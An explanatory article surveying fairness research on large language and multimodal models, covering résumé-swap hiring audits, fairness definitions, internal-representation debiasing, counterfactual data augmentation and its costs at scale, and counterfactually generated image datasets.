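# Fairness in Large Language and Multimodal Models: Counterfactual Generation at Scale and Debiasing of Internal Representations

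## What do fairness, counterfactual and representation mean here?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. Multimodal models also work with images, sound or video. Fairness researchers study whether these models treat people differently because of gender, race, age or a similar characteristic, and how to prevent it. Much of this work uses two kinds of methods. The first builds pairs of texts or images that differ only in such a characteristic, and uses them to test or retrain a model. The second changes the numbers that encode a person inside the model, so that the characteristic stops influencing the output.

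Suppose two résumés are identical except that one belongs to Daniel Harris and the other to Laura Harris. An employer has a language model score each résumé from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone who scores above 70. If Daniel gets 73 and Laura gets 68, only the first name can explain the difference, provided the model always gives the same text the same score.

Economists devised this test for human recruiters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe how Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and found in 2004 that distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Gao and colleagues then ran the test on language models. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview, and for gender they compared 48,048 matched pairs per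 model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, selected men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no detectable gap. So it is unsafe to assume that a model's bias favours the historically advantaged group.

The employer could also show the model both résumés at once and ask for the better one. The order of the résumés then affects its choice. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports effects of both position and gender. A review in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects under study. Scoring each résumé separately removes the order effect, but the models remain sensitive to how the prompt is worded.

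### Equal rates and equal treatment

Gender in this example is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that should not unfairly affect a decision. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) lists the attributes that United States federal law protects, including age, colour, disability, national origin, race, religion and sex. The choice of which attributes deserve protection is a legal and moral one that comes before any mathematics. $A$ denotes the attribute, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the person would do the job well) and $\hat{Y}$ the model's decision (1 for an interview).

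Group fairness means that some rate comes out equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The simplest version compares interview rates, and the difference is the demographic parity gap:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\right|$$

The true-positive-rate gap compares only the people who would do the job well:

$$\Delta_{TPR} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)\right|$$

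Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equal opportunity, which requires a zero true-positive-rate gap between groups. They thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An employer can meet parity by interviewing the best men and a random selection of women, as long as it interviews the same percentage of each group. Parity also rules out even a perfect predictor if the two groups differ in $Y$. But equal opportunity relies on the recorded $Y$, so if past managers rated women's work unfairly, a model can have no gap on those ratings and still reproduce the unfairness.

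Counterfactual fairness concerns the individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute $a$ and other observed features $x$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a}(U)=y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U)=y \mid x, a\big)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. $U$ stands for background factors that nobody observes, such as talent or family circumstances, and the subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the value to which the attribute is set. In words: given everything known about Laura, the model's decision about her would be the same had she been a man.

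Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations stating which variables influence which. One first infers from Laura's actual résumé what her background factors probably are, then sets gender to male in the equations, and finally recomputes everything that depends on gender and runs the predictor again. Because of this last step, the result can differ from a plain name swap. If the causal model has gender influencing career breaks, the counterfactual Laura may no longer have the two-year gap in her employment history, which a name swap would leave in place. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, build both kinds of counterfactual for tabular records. In one set only the attribute flips, and in the other a small language model also changes the features it predicts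 the attribute affects. Whether either kind is a valid counterfactual is disputed.

Removing the attribute from the input does not guarantee fairness in this sense. Kusner and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges that group even though it never uses race. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is fair in this sense, because including race makes it possible to separate taste in cars from aggression.

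A model can have equal rates without being counterfactually fair, or be counterfactually fair without having equal rates, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work, half of each as engineers and half as nurses. For each job there are five men and five women at every skill level from 1 to 10, and anyone at level 5 or above can do the work. Gender influences neither a person's skill nor their choice of job. Model P interviews male engineers from level 5 but female engineers only from level 7, and does the reverse for nurses. Model Q interviews everyone at level 7 or above, but from a different pool of 100 men and 100 women. A professional association has passed the advertisement to its strongest female members, so 60 women and 40 men in this pool reach level 7, and another 20 women and 40 men are at level 5 or 6.

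| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women interviewed | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0.20 |
| Qualified men interviewed | 50 of 60 | 40 of 80 |
| Qualified women interviewed | 50 of 60 | 60 of 80 |
| True-positive-rate gap | 0 | 0.25 |
| Decisions that would change with the applicant's gender | 40 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Model P passes both group tests, even though its decision for one applicant in five would change if the applicant's gender were different. Model Q's decision would not change for any applicant, but the model fails both tests.

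Model Q's result requires that skill and gender be correlated in the pool. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, proved that when the background factors are independent of the attribute, counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity. They also argued for the converse, that any predictor with equal rates becomes counterfactually fair if we declare its output to be the background factor. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first result, under suitable causal assumptions, and rejects the second. His counterexample amounts to grading on a curve, with each applicant scored relative to the average and spread of their own group. Men and women then have identical distributions of scores. But whether Laura would have scored the same as a man depends on how her rank among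 women relates to the rank she would have held among men, and no data can settle that because nobody observes the same person as both. Silva seems to be right, since calling an output a background factor does not give it a causal role.

Some real language models behave much like Model P. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School discusses an audit in the journal *PNAS* in which language models penalized women in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones. The two penalties nearly cancelled, so the average gap was close to zero. But in occupations with fewer than 10% women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

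The counts from Gao and colleagues show a similar difference between the average and the individual case. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. The difference between these counts gives the 1.92-point gap, but the decision changed with the name in all 2,577 of these pairs, or 5.4% of the total. Some of those changes probably have nothing to do with gender, since two male names can also produce different answers.

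### From a name to a direction

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. The second family of methods works on the model's internal representations. A representation is the vector of numbers a model uses to encode an input at some layer, and its value during a particular run is called an activation.

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. In the notation of Anderson and colleagues, with normalisation left out, layer $\ell$ does this to the vector $\mathbf{h}$ at each position:

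$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}' + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{h}')$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because of attention, the vectors for "managed a team of six", halfway down the page, can contain information about the name at the top. Because every layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can read it or add a vector to it at any layer, while the rest of the computation runs as usual.

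Attributes such as gender often correspond to directions in this space. A common way to find a gender direction is to run the model on many texts about men and many about women, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. An activation's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents the text as being about a man or a woman. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses this method to find race and gender directions in each layer.

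A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from the activations. A linear probe, the usual form, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total to a probability. If a probe can guess gender from unseen résumés far better than chance, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when scoring the résumé. To test whether it does, Anderson and colleagues use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from the run with the altered attribute into the run on the original and measure how much the output changes. Even then, a direction may partly encode other features, because models encode more features than they have dimensions and the directions overlap.

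Representations matter for fairness partly because a model can infer an attribute that nobody stated. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Karvonen and Marks found that models' decisions shifted when they added a line to anonymised résumés about membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They concede that a college also signals prestige and region. But the effect shrank considerably when they neutralised race directions extracted from a separate synthetic dataset, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

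### Matching images and describing them

A vision-language model processes both images and text, and the term covers two different designs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the model outputs the similarity between them. Given a photograph of Laura and the captions "an engineer" and "a nurse", CLIP can rank the captions but cannot write one. Models such as LLaVA and GPT-4o generate text. LLaVA converts the picture into a series of vectors and feeds them to a language model along with the prompt, so the answer can be a paragraph.

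A matching model is biased when it rates some groups' images as more similar to certain words than other groups' images. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that CLIP and two related models associate White people with words for a collective in-group more than they do Latino, Asian or Black people, though all the faces came from one American database. In a generating model, the bias is in what the text says or leaves out about the person.

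### Where to intervene, and at what scale

Gallegos and colleagues sort methods by the stage at which they act, which yields four places to intervene:

- Training data: add or rewrite examples so that the attribute no longer predicts the outcome. This requires a reliable way to change the attribute in a text or image, and a model that one can retrain.
- Weights, the learned numbers that define the model: adjust them with a training objective that penalises unequal treatment. This requires the weights themselves and the computing power to train them.
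- Activations: change them while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internal states, which companies that sell a model only as an online service seldom give to outsiders.
- Outputs: correct the score or rewrite the text afterwards. This requires no access to the model, but the correction that Hardt and colleagues propose does require each person's protected attribute and a sample of cases with known outcomes.

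An employer can try to avoid all four by adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids discrimination. This often works in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that it stopped working once they added realistic detail, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Carrasco Farré notes that in the *PNAS* audit a request for neutrality had almost no effect, while a request to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%.

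Applying any of these methods to current models is a problem of scale in four senses. The most obvious is model size. Gao and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (individual weights), and a method that retrains the whole network gets more expensive as models grow. Findings also don't carry over reliably between sizes. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-coded names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap, although the two models differ in version as well as size.

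Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups to compare. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 groups and 3,160 pairwise comparisons. Testing one attribute at a time requires fewer comparisons but can miss effects specific to a combination of attributes. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women overall and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An audit of gender alone would have found a penalty for men but missed that it fell on Black men in particular.

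Each additional modality is another source of information about an attribute such as gender. A video job application can reveal gender through the applicant's name, face and voice, so removing the name from the text still leaves the face and voice. Adewumi and colleagues cite a case study of automated video interviews in which combining modalities increased bias.

The last sense concerns the outputs. The formulas above work for yes-or-no answers, but language models mostly produce text. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines the résumé summaries that models write, where the name can change how the summary frames the candidate. If Daniel's summary calls him decisive and Laura's calls her supportive, someone must decide how to turn those words into a number before there is a $\hat{Y}$ to compare.

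## Why is swapping identity words in training text hard to scale?

Training data is the earliest place to intervene. A model that reads "he" near "engineer" more often than "she" will probably learn to associate engineers with men. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) counters this by adding copies of training examples with the protected attribute changed. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the name and a procedure with four steps:

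1. Write a list of word pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and actor/actress.
2. Replace every listed word in the training text with its partner. "The doctor ran because he is late" becomes "The doctor ran because she is late".
3. Add the altered copy to the original and keep all labels as they were.
4. Train the model on both.

If $D$ is a dataset of inputs $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new dataset is

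$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

Suppose "engineer" occurs with "he" in 80 sentences and with "she" in 20. In the swapped copy, it occurs with "he" in 20 and with "she" in 80, so the combined text has 100 of each. The same happens to every other occupation, and nobody has to know beforehand which ones carry a stereotype.

The early experiments were on coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. Lu and colleagues cut the average gap between how strongly one system linked occupations to "he" and to "she" by 66%, with no loss of accuracy. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote test sentences about 40 occupations in which the pronoun's gender has no bearing on the right answer. On the harder type of sentence, a neural system scored 74.9 out of 100 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 47.7 when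 it did not. After they retrained it with a gender-swapped copy of the data, placeholders instead of names, and less biased word vectors, the scores were 62.4 and 60.3. The average stayed at 61.3 because the system lost about as much on the stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others, which suggests it had been using the stereotype to get answers right.

The coreference training set had 1.3 million words. Large language models train on trillions, and the problems below grow with the amount of text.

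### Where word lists go wrong

Lu and colleagues picked their word pairs by hand. The list has no entry for "spokesman" or "guy", so swapping leaves those words unchanged. It also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "sire" with "dam", so a program that follows it literally turns "the governor vetoed the bill" into "the matron vetoed the bill", and "the dam burst" into "the sire burst". A longer list misses fewer words but includes more words with double meanings.

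Grammar causes errors even when the word list is correct. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "I read her book". Lu and colleagues chose between the two with part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role. Later tools still made mistakes. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) tested two of them on a sentence beginning "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek". One produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing.

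Swapping is harder in languages with grammatical gender, because other words must agree with the noun. Making the engineer a woman in "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) changes four of the six words, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must agree with it, and writes the new forms. It got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but those figures include the many words that needed no change. Of the Spanish words whose gender had to change, it changed about 74%. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), for example, it could change the engineer and leave the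 writer masculine, because it had no information that both nouns referred to the same person. Even so, training on the altered text reduced gender stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

A grammatical swap can produce a false statement. "She gave birth in May" becomes "He gave birth in May", which is true of some transgender men but of very few people overall, and "Queen Elizabeth" becomes "King Elizabeth". To avoid this, Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to someone with a proper name. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this exception can make bias worse. If a text introduces Tom and then says he is a powerful executive, the swapped copy repeats the passage unchanged, so the combined corpus links "he" with "executive" twice as often as the original did.

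Their remedy was to swap the names too. They matched the 2,500 most common American men's names with the 2,500 most common women's names, by frequency and by how strongly each name is associated with one gender. Both criteria are necessary. If James, a very common name, became Sybil, a rare one, Sybil would appear mostly in passages about men and become a marker of maleness. With name swapping, the average effect size on tests of gender association was 0.95, compared with 1.39 for the best version of CDA without it. Zhao and colleagues' placeholders avoid the matching problem, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues that real text contains names, so the associations can return once the model is in use.

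Other attributes have no word pairs. Race has more than two values, and "black" and "white" often mean colours, which is why some earlier tools left them out. Age can be implied by a number, as in "I was born 25 years ago". To change the religion in "she goes to church on Sunday", a program would have to change both the building and the day. Most sentences don't mention a person's race or religion, so the program would have to insert it, which can suggest that it is relevant, as in "an Asian plumber fixed the sink".

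CDA also assumes that the label remains correct after the swap. Qian and colleagues give hate speech as an exception. Some definitions include only attacks on minoritised groups, so changing the target of a hateful sentence from women to men may make its label wrong.

### 240 versions of one sentence

Suppose someone solved all these problems and wanted to balance four attributes together. With two genders, six racial groups, five age bands and four religions, the number of versions of a sentence about one person is

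$$2 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 = 240$$

If four attributes have 2, 6, 5 and 4 possible values, a sentence about one person has 240 versions, the original and 239 counterfactuals. A sentence about two people has $240^2 = 57{,}600$, and a photograph of one person would also need 240. Changing one attribute at a time takes only $1 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 13$ counterfactuals but, like single-attribute tests, can miss combinations such as older Muslim women.

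To estimate the cost, suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens. In a small Wikipedia corpus that Lu and colleagues used, 7,579 of 36,718 sentences (20.6%) contained a gendered word. If the same share holds and these sentences are of average length, adding one swapped copy of each adds 2.06 trillion tokens. Assume also a model with 70 billion parameters, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a common rule of thumb for training), chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

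| | Tokens (trillions) | Chip-hours (millions) | Cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Extra for one swapped copy | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Extra for 13 copies, one attribute at a time | 26.8 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Extra for all 239 copies | 493 | 144 | 288 |

A company that can pay for the original training run can probably also afford to train on one swapped copy. Training on all 239 would cost about 50 times as much as the original run, not counting the cost of writing them. If one sentence in a hundred is wrong, even one copy would contain about 20 billion tokens of faulty text, far more than people could check.

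Counterfactual data substitution, an older variant by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, avoids the extra tokens by swapping the identity words in each document with probability 0.5 and keeping only the resulting version. They chose this partly because duplicating a corpus makes nearly every word count even and leaves hardly any word that occurs just once, unlike in natural text. The same idea works with 240 identities if a program picks one version of each passage at random. The corpus then stays at 10 trillion tokens and is balanced on average, but someone still has to write good versions.

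### Training a rewriter on human edits

Qian and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, trained a neural network to change the identity words in a text. They first had 524 crowdworkers rewrite passages over five months, which produced PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 pairs of original and altered text. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, roughly 15% change race, and roughly 15% change age.

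The 406-million-parameter rewriter receives a passage, a word in it and a target attribute, and changes whatever depends on that word. Given a passage about Queen Victoria, the word "her" and the target "man", it produced a fluent but historically false account of a King Victor who was obliged to live with his mother. Qian and colleagues accept such errors but warn against using the method on data for detecting misinformation. They also kept passages where a person's new gender does not match a body part the text mentions, to include transgender people.

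To alter a whole corpus, the researchers picked one identity word per passage and one new attribute at random, then replaced the original passage with the altered version. They rejected an alternative network that scored slightly better on some measures of quality because it generated text 16 times more slowly, which mattered at this scale. A word list still determined which words the program could select.

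They then trained a model called FairBERTa on the altered corpus and compared it with RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on the original text. With 16 gigabytes of text, one benchmark showed bias in 36.1% of gender comparisons for RoBERTa and 19.9% for FairBERTa. With 160 gigabytes, the share fell only from 40.6% to 35.7%, and for age it rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. A second benchmark showed slightly more racial bias in the FairBERTa trained on the larger corpus, while a third showed much less bias overall. Accuracy on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. The weaker effect on the larger corpus suggests the method may not scale well, though the two corpora also differ in content.

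Rewriting the examples for a specific task and fine-tuning on them gave the clearest improvement. For the larger RoBERTa, the share of answers that changed when the rewriter altered a person's identity fell from 4.66% to 3.23%. But the same rewriter produced both the training examples and the test, so the test cannot reveal bias in wordings that the rewriter handles badly.

### Larger models as rewriters

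Since PANDA, researchers have used general-purpose language models for the rewriting, which removes the need for crowdworkers. An early study, *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3.5 to write counterfactuals for training smaller models. These edits changed the correct answer to a task and were unrelated to social bias. Training on them raised accuracy on sentiment analysis by about 11 points but lowered the score by 4 points on a dataset about relations between entities, a task that GPT-3.5 itself did badly. Within the Llama 2 family, increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters did not by itself produce better counterfactuals.

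Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, use a large model to improve ordinary gender swaps. They first swap the words on a list, so gendered words missing from the list are still not swapped. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rephrases each swapped sentence with more context, to make it more like the text that models normally train on. Finally, they drop the 30% of sentences that the target model (the smaller model they want to debias) is most uncertain about, and fine-tune it on the rest.

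Their measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy. For each sentence $\tilde{x}$ they sample several rephrasings, put those that imply one another into the same group, and add up the probabilities within each group. If $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the groups, then

$$SE(\tilde{x}) \approx -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(C_j \mid \tilde{x})$$

A high value suggests that the sentence is ambiguous or too difficult for the target model to learn from.

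One of their main tests is StereoSet, a benchmark that offers several ways to complete a sentence. For "The girl was very ___", the options might be "gentle" (stereotypical), "tough" (anti-stereotypical) and "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score $SS$ is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotypical option more probable than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score $LMS$ is the percentage in which it finds a meaningful option more probable than the meaningless one, so 100 is ideal. A third score combines them:

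$$ICAT = LMS \times \frac{\min(SS,\ 100 - SS)}{50}$$

A perfect model gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. The last column below is from CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark that compares a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. Its ideal score is 50.

| Model and treatment | SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
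| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, context-aware CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, context-aware CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

The added context mainly benefits language ability. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, and adding context recovered nearly all of them. The further reduction in bias is small, about one point on StereoSet for each model. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 262 sentence pairs about gender, BERT's improvement over plain CDA amounts to four pairs. When Parihar and colleagues fine-tuned the models on practical tasks, including guessing a person's occupation from a biography, context-aware CDA reduced bias about as much as plain CDA did.

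The combined score, ICAT, can also mislead. Self-Debias, which adjusts word probabilities while the model runs, beat context-aware CDA on ICAT for both models. But on BERT it barely changed the stereotype score (59.34), and its advantage came from a higher language score. Another method gave BERT an almost ideal stereotype score of 49.16 but a language score of only 50.25. The stereotype score means little in that case because the model could no longer distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

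Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). They found that many sentence pairs in benchmarks including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs express no recognisable stereotype or differ in more than the group they name. A score of 50 on such pairs does not establish that a model is unbiased. Gallegos and colleagues add that research on bias often fails to specify who is harmed and how.

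The five target models in the 2026 study are BERT, GPT-2, DistilBERT, T5 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, all much smaller than the models in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Context-aware CDA also needed about 75 to 85 passes through the debiasing text before it overtook plain CDA on BERT. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would work, or be affordable, on the models that employers use.

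### What a model learns from the copies

The benefits of CDA may not extend far beyond the words it changes. Nicholas Meade and colleagues compared five debiasing techniques, including CDA, in 2022 and found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to tell whether a technique had removed bias or just damaged the model. The techniques were also less consistent on race and religion than on gender.

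In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation from a related setting, where counterfactuals are small edits that change the correct answer. For example, if a caption says a woman's two children are eating pizza, "the two children are eating something" is true, and replacing "eating" with "drinking" makes it false. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb. It can then miss the error when "two" becomes "three", which it might have caught without the extra data.

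They proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. If the edits change only some of the features that determine the answer, the other features look irrelevant, and training on the edits can be worse than no augmentation. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal. In their experiments, RoBERTa was 70.0% accurate on an unfamiliar dataset after training on counterfactuals and 73.8% accurate after training on ordinary examples. For BERT, an earlier model trained on less text, the two were about equal (60.2% and 59.7%). Counterfactuals helped RoBERTa only when it had fewer than about 2,000 training examples. If stronger models do gain less from counterfactuals, today's much larger models may gain even less.

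Identity swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but incomplete edits seem to be a problem for identity swaps too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that swapping only the listed words left indirect bias in place. Words such as "football" and "business" can stay associated because both appeared near masculine words before the swap. When they also swapped names, the most biased words clustered by gender about half as much.

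Adding context creates a further risk if the program always chooses the most likely context. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, consider a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, positive reviews usually come from people who liked it, but one in ten comes from a sarcastic reviewer who didn't. If the reviewers had felt the opposite, the sincere one's tone would have been negative and the sarcastic one's neutral. If the program treats every reviewer as sincere, the classifier never sees the neutral version and may treat it differently. They proved that, in general, counterfactuals based only on the most likely context do not guarantee invariance. A language model that expands "she works part-time" could make a similar mistake by always giving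 childcare as the reason, which would put a stereotype back into the data. Mouli and colleagues recommend sampling from all the likely contexts instead.

### Augmenting preferences instead of text

Augmenting the data used to train a reward model may take less work than augmenting a pretraining corpus, because the dataset is far smaller. Developers train a reward model on comparisons in which people chose one of two answers, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Correcting one reward model could therefore influence every language model trained with it.

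Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five stylistic biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). These are not social biases, so the results do not show that the approach would make a model fairer to women or Black applicants.

They began with comparisons in which neither answer had the stylistic feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add it, for instance by making the answer vaguer, and the original chosen answer stayed the preferred one. Fine-tuning on these new comparisons trains the reward model not to favor vague answers. After fine-tuning, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 32.5% of test comparisons, down from 39.4%. Their overall scores on a standard reward-model benchmark barely changed.

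The change in disagreement varied widely by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured those two features more than people did. The human judgements cover only 100 comparisons per feature, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

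A test design used on reward models would also be useful for identity swaps. When a language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it may also polish the wording, and the reward model might respond to the polish. The test therefore has the language model rewrite the altered answer to undo the change, then compares the two rewritten versions, which share most of the polish.

Applying this method to social bias would require different training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted the reward model to stop rewarding a feature, so they always put it in the losing answer. If the losing answer always mentioned a man, the model would learn to give lower scores to answers that mention men. One would instead copy each comparison, swap the gender in both answers, and keep the same winner. This could still overcorrect. When Lu and colleagues combined CDA with a second treatment that removed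 gender from a coreference system's trained word vectors, the system's average bias went from 2.74 in favour of men to 2.03 in favour of women.

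## How are counterfactual images made in large numbers, and what have they revealed?

Swapping words has no direct equivalent for images. A woman's gender affects thousands of pixels in a photograph, and a program has no list of which ones to change. An image generator can draw both versions from captions, such as "a photo of a Hispanic female doctor" and "a photo of an Asian male doctor", but it composes each picture from scratch, so the two doctors may also differ in surroundings, clothes and pose. If a vision-language model then describes the two people differently, the surroundings or the clothes could be the cause. Such a factor is a confounder, meaning that it varies along with the attribute under study, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

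### Generating 5.4 million images and keeping 3%

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, found a way to hold most of the picture constant, and used it to build a large dataset of the same name. They began with captions made from a template: a prefix, two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". The attributes came from lists of six races, two genders and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Combining two lists at a time gives 12 race-gender pairs, 10 physical-gender pairs and 30 physical-race pairs, or 52 in all. With 4 prefixes and 260 occupations, that makes

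$$4 \times 260 \times 52 = 54{,}080 \text{ captions}$$

The images were generated in counterfactual sets. A race-gender set, for example, has 12 images that should show the same scene with a different person in each.

Their generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. At each step, a component called cross-attention computes how strongly each word in the caption should affect each region of the picture. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt copies these values, known as attention maps, from one caption's picture to another's, so the layout carries over and the changed words mainly affect how the person looks.

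The number of steps that share maps matters. With too many, the Asian man may keep the outline of the Hispanic woman he replaces, and with too few, the background changes. The best number differs from picture to picture, so Howard and colleagues generated every set 100 times with randomly chosen amounts of sharing. This produced 5,408,000 images in 312,000 sets, which then went through three filters:

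- Similarity: CLIP had to rate every image as at least 0.2 similar to its caption and to the other images in its set. This left 21,359 sets.
- Unsafe content: a classifier looked for sexual and other unsuitable images. This left 21,116 sets.
- Visible attributes: CLIP compared each image with labels such as "a female person" and "a male person". A set survived only if enough of its images matched the intended label best. This left 13,824 sets.

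The final dataset has 170,832 images, about 3% of those generated, and covers 158 of the 260 occupations. Large sets were the least likely to pass the filters, because one bad image can disqualify the whole set. Of the sets with 12 images, 7.6% passed every filter, compared with 0.8% of those with 30. Varying race, gender and physical characteristics together would require sets of 60, so the method would probably discard even more images.

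People judged that 90.8% of 1,200 race-gender images matched their captions before the visible-attributes filter was applied. The most common fault was that the person's gender was not visible, often because they faced away. The generator also failed to produce a woman in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, but had no such failures with Middle Eastern men. After the last filter, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

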